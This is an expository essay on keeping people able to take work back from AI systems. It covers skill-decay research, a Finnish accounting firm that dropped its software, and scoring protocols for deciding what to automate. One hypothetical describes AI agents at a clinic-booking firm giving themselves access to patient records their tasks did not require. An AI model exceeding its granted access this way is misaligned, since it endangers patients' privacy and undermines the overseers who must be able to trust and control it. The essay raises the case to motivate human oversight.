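# Preserving human competence so that delegation to AI can be reversed

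## What it takes to reverse delegation

In debates about automation and artificial intelligence (AI), human competence means people's ability to do work without the machine that normally does it. When people hand work to a machine they stop practising it, and after some years they may no longer be able to do it. Often nobody minds, and few drivers with an automatic gearbox regret that they can't change gear by hand. The loss matters where somebody might want the work back, and some organisations spend money to guard against it: airlines have pilots fly by hand, the US Navy has gone back to teaching navigation by the stars, and hospitals rehearse for computer outages. AI adds many more tasks that people can hand over, including analysis and judgement that few people used to think of as work for machines.

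People can take a task back from an automated system only if enough of them can still do it, or can learn it again in the time available. Because people lose abilities they do not use, preserving this option requires keeping them in practice while the system is still working well.

### Delegation, reversal and fallback

Delegation here means giving an automated system a task that people used to do, so that they no longer do it routinely. Writers on AI often use the word more broadly. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines it as a sequence of decisions about allocating tasks, together with a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. That would cover a manager who gives an AI agent (a program that carries out many steps on its own) a job the manager still does on other days. The narrower meaning fits better here because what matters for competence is whether people have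 stopped doing the work.

Reversing delegation means that people take the task back, permanently or for an extended period. A pilot who disconnects the autopilot for a rough approach has not reversed delegation, because the takeover lasts only a few minutes. Neither has a firm that swaps one software supplier for another, because its staff still do not do the work. Switching a system off and letting the activity lapse is not reversal either, though it may be sensible when the activity was not worth much.

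Reversing delegation takes more than switching off the AI system. Frimpong (2026) writes in *AI Debris* that organisations which withdraw a system often expect the old human capability to return by itself, but skilled staff may have left and those who remain may have lost confidence in their judgement. One of Frimpong's two cases is the Dutch tax authority, which used a self-learning algorithm from 2013 to 2019 to flag possible fraud in childcare benefits. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. In 2021, when the algorithm was no longer in use, the state had paid redress to fewer than half of the victims it recognised. The case is good evidence that harm and unfinished work outlast a system, but not that staff lost skills. Frimpong's other case, a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned, is not evidence of lost skill either, because nobody has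 documented how Amazon's recruiters worked afterwards.

A fallback is an arrangement for continuing the work, perhaps at a lower level, when the usual system is unavailable or no longer trusted. Paper forms in a hospital are one example. A fallback may be enough for a short outage, and in a longer one it gives people time to organise a reversal.

Some AI guidance already recommends that delegation be reversible. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI agents, requires that a team be able to reassign any delegated task to a person "without friction or stigma". Its reason is that organisations under productivity pressure increase delegation without later reducing it. The rule is sound, but it depends on having a person who can do the task, which a rule about reassignment cannot ensure.

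### The argument and the first objections

The case for preserving competence in advance has four steps:

1. People may one day want to take a delegated task back, because the system fails, because an attacker has compromised it, or because it pursues aims they did not intend.
2. Taking the task back requires people who can do it.
3. Such people do not persist without practice.
4. So people must preserve the competence before they need it.

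An organisation may need to return work to people even if its AI system has been reliable for years. A record of reliability comes from ordinary operation and ordinary faults, so it gives little information about what an attacker might do or whether the system's aims differ from those of its users. Greater reliability usually weakens the case for planning a return to manual work, and organisations mostly drop an automated system to install a better one. But a replacement built in the same way may share the original's defect.

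Instead of keeping its own staff practiced at a delegated task, a firm can hire specialists when it needs them or keep a second, independent AI system. Both are often cheaper. But hiring works only if someone has kept the skill, and if every firm in an industry delegates the task and counts on hiring from the others, there is nobody to hire. A second system works well when the first breaks down, but it helps less when the doubt is about a system's aims, because someone has to judge which system to believe when the two disagree.

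Besides capable people, reversal requires someone with the authority to order it and contracts that allow it. The staff need tools that work without the system and records they can read. There must also be enough staff, because a system may do in an hour what once occupied a floor of clerks, and five experts, however skilled, cannot do a task ten thousand times a day. Competence is the easiest of these requirements to overlook, because an inventory will show missing tools but not missing skills.

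Researchers who study automation observed long ago that skill depends on practice. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) considers operators who monitor an automated industrial plant and must intervene when something goes wrong. Automation removes the practice they need to intervene well. An experienced operator brings the plant smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while a novice makes it oscillate around the target. After long enough spent only monitoring, the experienced operator may have become a novice again. Operators also have to take over when the process is already misbehaving, so they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge also reported a worry that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. The systems that least often need human intervention may therefore need the most spending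 on training.

Bainbridge was writing about operators taking over in a control room. Reversing delegation usually gives people more time to adjust, but then requires them to keep doing the work for months. Bainbridge also notes that automatic shutdown is the straightforward solution where stopping a process is simple and cheap, and that only processes such as an aircraft in flight have to be kept running. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's irony to AI agents and argues that extended use of them wears down the critical judgement needed to supervise them.

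Some skills, however, last for years without use, and people often relearn faster than they first learned. How fast a skill fades depends largely on the kind of skill. But forgetting is only one way an organisation loses competence. Engineers who remember everything still retire, and if a firm has delegated their work, no junior engineers are learning it. *The generative paradox* (2026) proposes treating expertise as a stock that grows with opportunities to practise and shrinks through disuse, attrition and departures. The paper presents this as a hypothesis, not yet a validated measure, but it is a useful correction to a focus on forgetting alone.

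The most practical objection to the last step is that an organisation could wait and retrain people if the need arises, which would avoid paying for years of practice that may never be needed. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) argues formally, for people who check automated decisions, that training begun in response to a problem cannot protect the decisions made before that training takes effect. The choice therefore depends on lead time, the time between starting to train people and their being able to do the work. If the lead time is longer than the organisation can tolerate the task being undone or done badly, someone has to preserve the competence in advance. If it is shorter, waiting is the better policy. The argument therefore supports preserving competence for some tasks but not for others.

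### An accounting firm that took its work back

Organisations seldom give up automation that works, so there are few chances to see what their staff can still do without it. Researchers happened to be interviewing accountants at one firm when it gave up such a system. The firm, which they call AccComp, is a Finnish accounting company with nearly 1,000 employees. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) first reported the case, and *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) gave a fuller account.

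The task was fixed-asset accounting, which means recording how a client's buildings, machines and vehicles lose value over time. In Finland a company may write off one amount in its own accounts and a different amount for tax. Accountants have to track the difference from year to year, or it builds up into a mismatch that is very hard to trace. The official guidance gives little practical help. AccComp bought specialised software for this. An accountant typed in what an asset had cost and how it should depreciate, and the software calculated both sets of figures and filled in a report identical to the tax office's own form. It also prepared answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. The software was in use from 2008 to 2015 according to the later paper, but for over a decade according to the earlier one.

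In 2015 managers withdrew the software, which still worked, because they wanted one standard system for all accounting. The new system had no function for fixed assets, so the accountants went back to spreadsheets. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began to ask why balance sheets did not match. They did not match because nobody had been allocating the depreciation differences, which the old software had done automatically. According to the 2018 account, the firm had by then omitted this step for two years. One accountant said they "kind of didn't even know" that the step existed.

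The staff had lost both the ability to do the task and some of their knowledge of what it involved, so they could not say what they were missing. When managers asked them before the changeover which features the new system should have, they could not name the allocation function. According to one accountant, it had dropped out of the package as a "luxury feature". An organisation that asks its staff whether they could manage without a system may therefore get an honest but wrong answer.

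AccComp had taken some precautions against this danger. The software could display the reasoning behind its calculations, the supplier offered training, and the firm had appointed one accountant to attend it and teach the others. But the others rarely opened the explanations, paid little attention in the internal sessions, and sent reports to the tax office without checking them, although they were legally responsible for the contents. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain this with two feedback loops. Relying on the software made the work lighter and the staff complacent. They became less attentive and their skill declined, which made the task harder to do by hand and the software more attractive. Meanwhile, the good results gave managers no reason to enforce the training. The only accountant who had kept up left soon after the firm stopped using the software.

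Recovery took about two years and a lot of help. The accountants could still open old client files in an offline copy of the software, and they copied its finished forms into spreadsheets to work out how it had reached its figures. That resolved the simpler cases. They also studied tax law and the software's manual, consulted colleagues in other departments, and wrote their own manuals. The firm held workshops and sent the accountants on courses at the chamber of commerce, this time making attendance compulsory. For the hard cases, it hired consultants from the supplier whose software it had just dropped, and they traced the missing allocations and produced correct tax reports. By mid-2017, the accountants' skills were clearly improving.

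The AccComp case supports the claim that unused skill fades unnoticed, although one accountant had never handled fixed assets before the software arrived. She had no skill to lose, and the software had kept her from acquiring it. The case gives much weaker support to the conclusion that competence must be preserved beforehand, because AccComp had preserved very little and still regained its ability. It recovered because the errors could be corrected afterward, the old records were still readable, and outside consultants had kept the knowledge. If the firm had dropped the software because it no longer trusted the supplier, it would not have wanted to turn to those consultants.

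AccComp also shows that reversing delegation takes more than skill. The new system was less suited to the purpose than the old one, and one accountant who had mainly done basic bookkeeping now spent most of her time on fixed assets. The reversal did have authority behind it. When staff pleaded for the automation to be restored, managers answered that the accountants themselves should have the capability. Even so, the firm later tried to automate the more repetitive steps again. The accounting manager was glad the know-how had been recovered, but thought thin profit margins left no alternative.

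The evidence is thin in places. The researchers held 25 interviews with 16 people, only four of whom had experienced the loss of skill themselves. Much of the account relies on what those people remembered, though the mismatched balance sheets do not depend on anyone's memory. Nobody tested how well the accountants did the task without the software, either before or after.

### Doing without a system as a source of leverage

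AccComp's dependence on the software harmed the firm in ways beyond the errors. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues point out that as staff lose a skill, the software's supplier gains bargaining power over the firm. There is a similar but much broader argument about AI.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over society without any AI system seizing power. In its account, economies and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because institutions cannot run without human work. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and employers need staff who might strike. The paper's example is rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. If AI does the work and its profits pay the taxes, governments and firms everywhere could become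 less responsive to people in the same way, and competition would push out those that held back from using AI. People would also stop learning skills they expected AI to take over, which would speed up the process.

In that argument, leverage comes from being needed. Being able to do without a system also gives leverage, because what a party can get out of a bargain depends on how it would fare if the bargain fell through. A hospital whose doctors could read their own scans for a year, slowly but safely, can refuse a price rise, insist on an inspection, or switch off a system it has come to distrust, while a hospital without such doctors has to accept the terms on offer. The hospital may never use this power, but the threat has to be believable, and that requires enough doctors who are in practice. *Strategic Resilience Requires the Targeted Maintenance of Human Technical Capacities*, a position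 paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, applies the idea to whole societies. It warns that the loss of human skill compounds with supersession, in which AI is better at a task than the best human experts, and it proposes a standing reserve of people with critical technical skills. Whether people can back up a system that outperforms all of them is a separate and hard question.

This second kind of leverage is weaker than the first. A government funded by taxes on AI profits does not come to depend on its citizens again just because some of them can still do the old work. Maintaining unused skills also costs money that a competitor can save. Kulveit and colleagues expect measures that limit the influence of AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, since the more value a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes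 their scenario, observing that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalls in some trades, employers there will still need people, whose ordinary work will keep them in practice at no extra cost.

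## Which human abilities a reversal needs

No organisation can keep its staff practised in everything its machines do, so one that wants the option of taking work back has to know which abilities it would use. Doing the task is the obvious one, but a reversal draws on at least seven. A hospital pharmacy where an automated system works out and prepares the doses can illustrate them:

1. Doing the task means producing the result without the system, as when a pharmacist works out a child's dose and prepares it by hand.
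2. Judging output means telling whether a result is right, as when a pharmacist sees that a finished dose is ten times too strong.
3. Diagnosing a failure means finding its cause, perhaps a decimal point that went missing when the hospital changed its records software.
4. Bringing the system to a safe stop means halting it without causing new harm. Staff must hold back the doses the machine has already made and still get urgent drugs to the wards.
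5. Coordinating people means organising the manual work of many, so that urgent prescriptions go first and nobody fills the same one twice.
6. Deciding that a reversal is needed means recognising that the trouble goes beyond an isolated fault and that people should take the work back.
7. Teaching means passing the task on to people who have never done it.

One of these abilities can survive while another disappears. A passenger can pull a train's emergency brake without being able to drive the train, and airline pilots who rely on automation keep their hand control better than the thinking skills that manual flight also requires. At AccComp, the Finnish firm that gave up its accounting software, the accountants' loss showed mainly in what Rinta-Kahila and colleagues call procedural knowledge, such as how to calculate and report a write-off, as opposed to what a write-off is. The head of the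 accounting centre was still highly proficient, but when she asked one accountant where certain figures in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the software's report. AccComp's managers had the authority to withdraw the software but were not in a position to judge what that would involve, because, as Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found, they did not fully understand how many functions it contained or how heavily the staff relied on it.

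Coordination is easy to overlook when counting the people available to do a task. At ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, reviewers assess the submitted papers, and area chairs reconcile the assessments and help reach decisions. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* reports that submissions rose by 59.8 percent between 2024 and 2025 while the list of reviewers more than doubled. But the number of area chairs grew by only 31.9 percent, so each had about 14 submissions to handle instead of 12, even though there were more listed reviewers per submission.

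Deciding on a reversal can require understanding what the work is for, as well as how well the system does it. In *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Yao (2026) imagines an AI that carries out every specified task flawlessly and asks what people would still need to be able to do. One of the five capacities Yao lists is refusal and revision, the ability to reject an automated process and then rebuild the practice without it. Yao pairs the two because an option to refuse is of little use if the people who take it get delays and worse service. The argument is conceptual and measures nothing, but it identifies a kind of reversal that error monitoring would never prompt, such as when a benefits office wants its decisions back because the system applies a bad rule correctly.

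### Producing work and judging it

In *Execution and Evaluation*, Gan (2026) measured how US occupations divide between producing work and judging it. The US database O\*NET describes each occupation through short task statements, and a language model scored all 19,265 of them from 0 to 100 without seeing the occupations' titles. Gan calls the high-scoring tasks execution, which includes operating, drafting, computing and building, and the low-scoring tasks evaluation, which includes assessing, auditing, approving and diagnosing. The scale doesn't measure how routine the work is. Complex surgery, which is hardly routine, counts as execution, and the very routine work of checking a document against a fixed standard counts as evaluation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average occupation has an execution share of 0.68 and the average white-collar occupation 0.62. These are shares of task statements,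 not of working hours.

To check the scores, Gan had four people rate 200 randomly chosen statements. The model's ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with the four raters' average, and they predicted the average of any three raters better than the remaining rater did. But two raters typically differed by about 24 points on the same statement, so the score for any single task is rough.

The scores describe the content of work, not how well anybody does it. A firm could find that half of its staff's tasks are evaluation and still employ nobody able to spot a serious error. The scale also groups diagnosing a failure with approving a form, and it does not distinguish junior from senior work within an occupation. The scores are not evidence that AI is moving workers from producing work to judging it, since employment has grown more slowly in execution-heavy white-collar occupations since 2012 and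 Gan detected no break in that pattern after 2022.

A firm could still use the distinction to record which producing and checking activities its people perform after automation, as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* proposes. The record would show what chances to learn remain, but finding out what people had learned would require a test. Because skill is hard to measure, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest watching for the habits that maintain it: following what the system is doing, keeping up knowledge of the field and examining the results. All three habits had lapsed at AccComp years before anyone noticed a problem.

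### Taking a software service back from AI agents

Suppose a company runs an appointment-booking service for clinics. AI agents write the code, review it, release it and respond to alarms, while twelve engineers set priorities and approve plans. An engineer finds that several agents have been giving themselves access to patient records that their tasks did not require. The company no longer trusts agents built on the same model.

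| Period | What people have to do | Abilities most in demand |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | Withdraw the agents' access, freeze releases, keep bookings running | Deciding on the reversal, safe stop |
| First week | Find and undo harmful changes, repair urgent faults by hand | Judging, diagnosing, coordinating, some doing |
| First year | Maintain the software, staff the night shifts, train new engineers | Doing, coordinating, teaching |

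In the first hour of a reversal, someone with authority has to decide to reverse the delegation, and someone else has to stop the agents without stopping the service. Hardly anyone writes code at this stage. Stopping the agents safely takes an engineer who knows what they do every night, because the service will go down if nobody takes over some of those jobs, such as renewing security certificates.

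During the first week, the engineers have to work out which of several thousand recent changes did harm. They can no longer rely on automated reviews by the same model, and they need to find out which other checks actually ran, since code can compile even when a security scanner has failed to analyse it. Gan calculates the share of output that gets checked by adding what machines can check to what people have time to check of the rest. If machines can check 20 percent and people can cover half of the rest, 60 percent gets checked. If the volume then doubles and people have no more time, the share falls to 40 percent. The booking company has a large backlog and has just lost some of its automated checks, so someone must choose which changes the engineers read first.

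Reviewers who are out of practice can partly compensate by being more suspicious. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* gives a numerical example of an organisation that has kept no routine practice. When its automated checker fails, its staff detect 21.5 percent of errors if they wrongly flag 5 percent of sound work, and 50.6 percent if they accept wrongly flagging 20 percent. These figures come from a model, not from observed reviewers, but the trade-off is real. Greater suspicion makes releases safer but also causes more good changes to be discarded or delayed.

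Over the first year the work becomes ordinary engineering again, at a lower volume. Twelve people cannot match the agents' output, so the company cuts features and hires. The new hires have to learn code that no person wrote, from colleagues who mostly supervised its writing, and the company can recover only as fast as they can be taught. If a few experts answer every question themselves, they become a bottleneck. After its own reversal, AccComp changed how its teams shared knowledge to prevent another loss of skill. Each team was meant to keep the know-how among its members, with the team leader stepping in only when someone could not manage.

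Real reversals may start in a less orderly way than this one. At AccComp, diagnosis began months after people had resumed doing the work, and only because outsiders had judged the output.

### Choosing what to preserve

Which abilities to keep depends on how much harm follows if the task stops, how long people have before that harm becomes serious, the lead time, and whether there are other safeguards, which might include a paper procedure, an independent system or a neighbouring firm that still does the work every day. It makes sense to apply these criteria to each ability rather than to a whole job. In the booking company, a botched stop could do great harm within minutes, and an engineer needs days to learn the stopping procedure, so the company should keep several people practised in it, which it can do at little cost. It can let the ability to design new features weaken, because clinics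 can wait months for those.

The skill of typing in invoices is not worth preserving. If the system that reads invoices failed, some suppliers would get their money late, but most firms have weeks to pay, and a temporary worker can learn the job in a day or so. Suppliers also keep copies of their invoices and will ask for payment. The firm may still want somebody who can recognise a forged invoice, but that person does not need to practise typing.

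Yao adds another check by distinguishing a task that people no longer need to do from a practice that no longer teaches them anything. Few people still calculate with logarithm tables, and doctors don't need to work out every figure by hand, but they still have to notice when a number is clinically implausible. If junior accountants learn what a normal invoice looks like by entering thousands of them, the firm should find another way to teach that before it automates the data entry.

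Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, turn similar considerations into a scoring procedure. They work at an AI research lab of the bank Santander and set the numbers for financial services. An organisation takes each role through five gates in order and stops at the first failure:

1. Automation must bring a net benefit of at least 15 percent. Otherwise people keep the role.
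2. The risk of losing tacit knowledge, meaning judgement that comes from experience and that nobody can fully write down, must score below 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. Otherwise people keep the role.
3. The loss of resilience must score below 0.70. Otherwise people keep the role.
4. Regulatory exposure, which includes the cost of bringing human oversight back, must score below 0.70. Otherwise AI does the work and a person supervises.
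5. The damage to trust and staff morale must score below 0.70. Otherwise AI assists and a person decides.

A role that passes all five goes to AI under human supervision unless the weighted average of its four risk scores is below 0.60. Each risk score is also a weighted average. The resilience score is 0.35 × recovery + 0.35 × adversarial risk + 0.30 × correlation. Recovery depends on whether a manual backup exists and how much downtime the firm can tolerate. Adversarial risk depends on whether the role involves detecting new kinds of threat and how often it involves escalating cases. Correlation counts the automated systems that depend on the role.

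The paper applies the protocol to four invented roles, and automating any of them would yield a 50 percent net benefit. Invoice entry averages 0.10 across the risks, so the firm automates it. Incident triage, in which staff decide what to do when live software breaks, scores 0.82 for loss of resilience. People keep this role because it has no manual fallback, the firm can tolerate only an hour without it, and five automated systems depend on it. People also keep senior reviews of software design, which score 0.80 for tacit knowledge. AI assists with coaching for managers.

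The protocol requires an organisation to record why it keeps or drops a role, but there is little reason yet to trust its numbers. The weights and thresholds come from a consensus inside the lab. A comparison with past automation decisions is under way but has no results, and nobody has measured whether two analysts would score the same role alike. One input appears to be reversed, because a role that detects new kinds of threat gets a lower risk score than one that does not, although the firm would lose more by automating it. Suppose a triage team had the same backup, downtime and dependencies, but did detect new threats and escalated a tenth of its cases. It would score about 0.66 under the published formulas and pass the resilience gate. The protocol also counts training time towards tacit knowledge and tolerable downtime towards resilience, so it never directly compares the two, though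 that comparison determines whether a firm can wait while it retrains people.

Rodríguez Arias and colleagues add a warning for whole processes, because a firm can automate many small steps that each look safe. The warning applies when automated steps account for at least 80 percent of the working time, unless a regulator requires human involvement at some step. That exemption is doubtful because AccComp's accountants were legally responsible for their tax reports and still could not produce them unaided.

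### Whether judging output is enough

A full reversal needs people who can do the work, not just judge it, because with the AI system off there is no output to judge. Keeping people only as judges would be much cheaper, and it could be enough if the plan is to replace one AI system with another, or if a mechanical test can settle whether a result is right. Even then, the organisation needs a supply of good judges, and they may have to learn by doing the work.

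Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, tested this on a simple task. Eighteen people worked with a display on which a cursor pursued a moving target. Some controlled the cursor and others only monitored it, and both groups had to notice when the system's dynamics changed. The people in control detected changes faster and more accurately, and they kept an advantage from that experience when they later switched to monitoring. *The Internal Model* reports an experiment by the same researchers with sixteen people, in which an autopilot did the tracking for the people monitoring, and the change was a sudden one in how the controlled system responded.

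Eighteen people is a small sample, and a tracking task is very different from reviewing a contract or a computer program. The evidence for professional work is more indirect. Mitchell and colleagues argue from earlier research that people who review only the outputs of AI agents miss errors, and that intervening or taking over requires solid knowledge of the field. It is also unclear whether people can check work they could never have produced, a problem that becomes acute under supersession.

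Gan models what would happen to a profession if judgement comes from practice. In the model, people's skill in evaluation each year is what they retain from the previous year plus what they gain from hands-on work. Senior evaluators start as juniors, so if firms hire fewer juniors, the number of seniors does not change until the smaller groups reach that rank. It then declines slowly, with half of the eventual fall taking about 21 years if 3.3 percent of seniors are lost each year. An organisation could therefore stop training people by practice and see no shortage of senior evaluators for decades. Any model in which juniors become seniors would predict an eventual shortage. Gan's model differs in predicting that each remaining senior would also judge less well. Nobody has tested this, because the affected juniors have not yet become senior.

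People may be able to get the necessary practice without doing the work for customers. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* cites evidence from medical education that simulation combined with deliberate practice has produced better results than traditional clinical training for specific skills. Exercises could replace routine production in other fields too, if they cover a similar range of cases. A firm would have to check this for each task. It therefore seems most plausible that evaluators need to have done the work, at least in realistic exercises, but don't need to spend their careers doing it.

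Practice at monitoring a system, however, does not seem to help people control it. Kessel and Wickens found that people who had only monitored the system gained nothing from that experience when they began controlling it. If that holds for professional work, years spent approving an AI system's output will not prepare staff to take the task over, and an organisation that can provide only one kind of practice should have them do the task.

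## How fast unused skills decay and whether the loss becomes permanent

How often people need to practise a delegated task depends on how fast they lose the ability to do it. Psychologists have measured such losses since the early twentieth century, usually by training people, testing them, and testing them again after days or months without practice. Many of the tasks studied outside the laboratory were military. *The Doing* (2021), a review published by the US research organisation MITRE, notes that soldiers must stay ready for tasks they may never perform for real, and that automation creates the same problem for manual skills.

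Most people get worse at a skill without practice, but how much worse varies so widely between tasks that an average is a poor guide to any one of them. Whether the loss becomes permanent depends more on whether people resume the work and can find someone to teach them than on how much they forget.

### How much people lose

*Factors that influence skill decay and retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) was the standard reference on skill loss for two decades. It is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others, and it drew 189 results from 53 articles. Researchers express skill loss in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores spread. If a group's scores fall by one standard deviation, someone who was average after training now performs at what used to be the 16th percentile.

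Arthur and colleagues found almost no loss within a day and a large loss after more than a year. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, gives the loss after more than a year as 1.40 standard deviations in one place and 1.27 in another, and it is based on only three results. The losses in between do not rise steadily, at about 1.0 after one to seven days, 1.5 after one to two weeks, and 0.65 after one to three months. Researchers had studied different tasks at different intervals, so the figures do not show how any single skill fades.

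Tatel repeated the analysis for skills that involve movement, such as typing or putting a breathing tube into a patient's windpipe. Among studies from the same years, the loss of accuracy within a week was smaller than in the older analysis, at 0.13 standard deviations. A likely reason is that the older analysis included tasks such as memorising nonsense syllables, which people forget almost at once.

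*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), the journal version of Tatel's dissertation, pools 1,344 results from 457 reports. It estimates that performance falls by 0.08 standard deviations a month when researchers measure accuracy, and by 0.06 when they measure speed or a mixture of the two. People lose half what they gained in training after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 for speed and 11 for mixed measures.

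Organisations should not base training schedules directly on those half-lives. In the dissertation, the length of the gap explained only 14 percent of the variation among accuracy results and 5 percent among speed results. Only 14 of the 493 gaps Tatel analysed were longer than a year. The straight line also cannot continue indefinitely. It implies that people would lose all their gains in accuracy soon after 15 months and would eventually perform worse than before they trained.

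The averages may also understate the loss. In more than a quarter of Tatel's results, people did better after the gap than before it, mostly when the gap was a week or less. Many researchers also report one score for a whole series of attempts, so a person who does badly on the first attempt but recovers by the third appears to have forgotten little. The first attempt matters in resuscitation, where the first chest compressions may decide whether the patient lives. Tatel cites one study in which 5 percent of medical students passed a test of first aid and basic life support two years after certification.

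Those students were beginners who had once completed a course. Delegation more often affects people with years of experience, and the evidence on them is thinner. *Competence retention in safety-critical professions* (2020) reviewed 40 studies published since 2010, 39 in medicine and one in aviation. The 23 studies with enough data to reconstruct retention curves showed that novices who did not practise lost their skills faster than novices who did, and faster than people with mixed or little experience. Good initial training also helped. The review found too little research on complex skills outside medicine to establish how fast an auditor's or a software engineer's skills would decline.

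### Why some skills fade faster than others

In the 1998 analysis, tasks that relied on thinking showed an average loss of 1.15 standard deviations, against 0.75 for physical tasks. Practice can make a movement automatic. A learner first follows rules with effort, then applies them with few mistakes, and eventually stops needing to think about them. Someone can ride a bicycle after ten years away without recalling any instructions, but a tax calculation requires remembering the steps, and forgetting one can spoil the result, as it did when AccComp's accountants stopped allocating depreciation differences. The nonsense syllables probably exaggerate the gap, though, since few jobs involve material with so little meaning.

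Accuracy also appeared to fade much faster than speed in 1998, with a loss of 1.02 standard deviations compared with 0.33 for speed. Arthur and colleagues had predicted this because learners reach their best accuracy early in training, which gives them an illusion of mastery. The contrast is less clear in the newer evidence, where Tatel could not statistically distinguish the monthly rates of decline for accuracy and speed. Accuracy gains disappear sooner partly because training improved accuracy by only 1.49 standard deviations, compared with 1.89 for speed.

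People can also trade speed for accuracy, or accuracy for speed. An engineer who is unsure after a long absence may work slowly but make no more errors than before, while a colleague keeps up the old pace and makes many. A test that measures only speed or only errors would miss the loss in one of them. An organisation that tests unaided performance should therefore record both, and tell staff beforehand which matters more.

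### Predicting retention for one task

Because averages are a poor guide to how quickly people forget a particular task, the US Army developed a way to score tasks individually. *User's Manual for Predicting Military Task Retention* (Rose, Radtke and colleagues, 1985) provides ten questions about a task, with points for each answer. The higher the total, the more slowly soldiers should forget the task. A table converts the total into the proportion of a unit that can still do the task correctly after a given time without practice, up to a year. The method's developers used field tests of Army troops both to derive it and to check it.

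Suppose soldiers have to start a generator by hand. The task has eight steps in a fixed order, and only a few steps show whether the previous one was done correctly. The table below gives scores for doing the task from memory and for doing it with an excellent instruction card attached to the machine. The manual omits the questions about steps when the card is that good.

| Question | From memory | With an excellent card |
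|---|---:|---:|
| Is there a job or memory aid? | No: 0 | Yes: 1 |
| How good is the aid? | Skipped | Excellent: 56 |
| How many steps are there? | Six to ten: 12 | Skipped |
| Must the steps follow a set order? | All of them: 5 | Skipped |
| Do the steps show whether the work is right? | Only a few: 11 | Skipped |
| Is there a time limit? | Yes, fairly easy: 35 | Yes, fairly easy: 35 |
| How much thinking does it take? | Simple: 28 | Simple: 28 |
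| How many facts must soldiers memorise? | One to three: 18 | None: 20 |
| How hard are the facts to remember? | Not hard: 31 | None to remember: 34 |
| How much manual skill does it take? | A little: 0 | A little: 0 |
| **Total** | **140** | **174** |

For a score of 140, the manual predicts that only 36 percent of soldiers will still be able to do the task 16 weeks after they last did it, even though the task is easy by most standards, with simple facts and a generous time limit.

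The card adds 34 points without any extra practice. If written instructions can fully describe a task, writing them well and keeping them beside the equipment may be cheaper than drilling everyone every few months. A card is less useful for diagnosing why the generator will not start. According to the manual, such aids help less with higher-level thinking than with fixed procedures.

The method has limits that matter outside the Army. It predicts how many people in a unit would pass a test, but not which of them would pass or how they would perform in an emergency. Its treatment of complexity also conflicts with later research. It gives fewer points to tasks with more steps, but Tatel found that people tend to retain complex tasks better than simple ones. The conflict may come from the choice of tasks, because the simple ones in Tatel's data were often artificial laboratory exercises that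 people had little reason to learn well. It would be unwise to assume that complexity protects a job's skills from decay.

### Overlearning and refreshers

Trainers can slow decay by having people continue to practise after they first meet the required standard, which psychologists call overlearning. Armies do this when they drill recruits in assembling a weapon until the recruits can do it under pressure. A meta-analysis by Driskell and colleagues in 1992 found that overlearning improved retention by a moderate 0.63 standard deviations. Arthur and colleagues found little effect, but 87 percent of the studies they analysed did not report enough to establish how much overlearning occurred. The extra practice probably helps most when it makes the skill automatic, but few courses continue for that long.

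Refreshers interrupt the decline after initial training. Tatel found that accuracy fell more slowly in studies where people had occasional opportunities to perform the task, even if the only opportunity was an earlier test. There is also some evidence that mentally rehearsing a procedure helps. Memory researchers have long found that people retain more from sessions spread over time than from the same hours in a single block, which favours several short refreshers over one long annual course.

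The best interval between refreshers is less certain. On Tatel's average line for accuracy, people lose about half a standard deviation after three months and nearly a whole one after nine. An organisation that could tolerate only the smaller loss would hold refreshers about every three months, provided that each one fully restored the skill. But *Competence retention in safety-critical professions* concludes that researchers have not yet determined the best interval. Tatel's average also comes mostly from sports, medical and laboratory tasks, so it may be badly wrong for a given job.

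The organisation would do better to measure how fast its own staff lose the skill. It could test some staff three months after they last did the task by hand and others after six or twelve. It should test different people at each interval, because a test at three months is practice for a test at six. The results would also supply the rate of loss that *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* uses to calculate how large a reserve of expertise must be.

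### What people keep after years without practice

A poor first attempt after a long break does not mean that a skill is gone. In 1906 the psychologist Edgar Swift reported learning to type over 50 days, stopping for more than two years, and then retraining for 11 days. Another researcher, Hill, learned to type over five months and tested how fast the skill came back after 25 years, and again after 50, when he was over 80. In these early studies, people had usually lost some of their skill but needed less practice to recover it than to learn it.

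The typing experiments had one or two subjects, often the researchers themselves, and typing changed little between training and retesting. They are still relevant to reversing delegation, because a reversal gives people more time to relearn than a brief takeover does. Most retention studies measure performance close to the first attempt after a break, so they overstate how much skill decay would hinder a slow reversal.

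### A model in which lost skill does not return

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, reach a much darker conclusion. They argue that once AI becomes good enough, people's skill can collapse and then become practically impossible to restore. Their model has two equations:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

H is human skill, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of tasks that people delegate. In the first equation, people learn at a rate α from the tasks they still do and forget at a rate β as they delegate. People learn fastest when their skill is middling, because beginners have little to build on and experts have little left to learn. The constant ε, set at 0.01, allows some learning even when H is 0.

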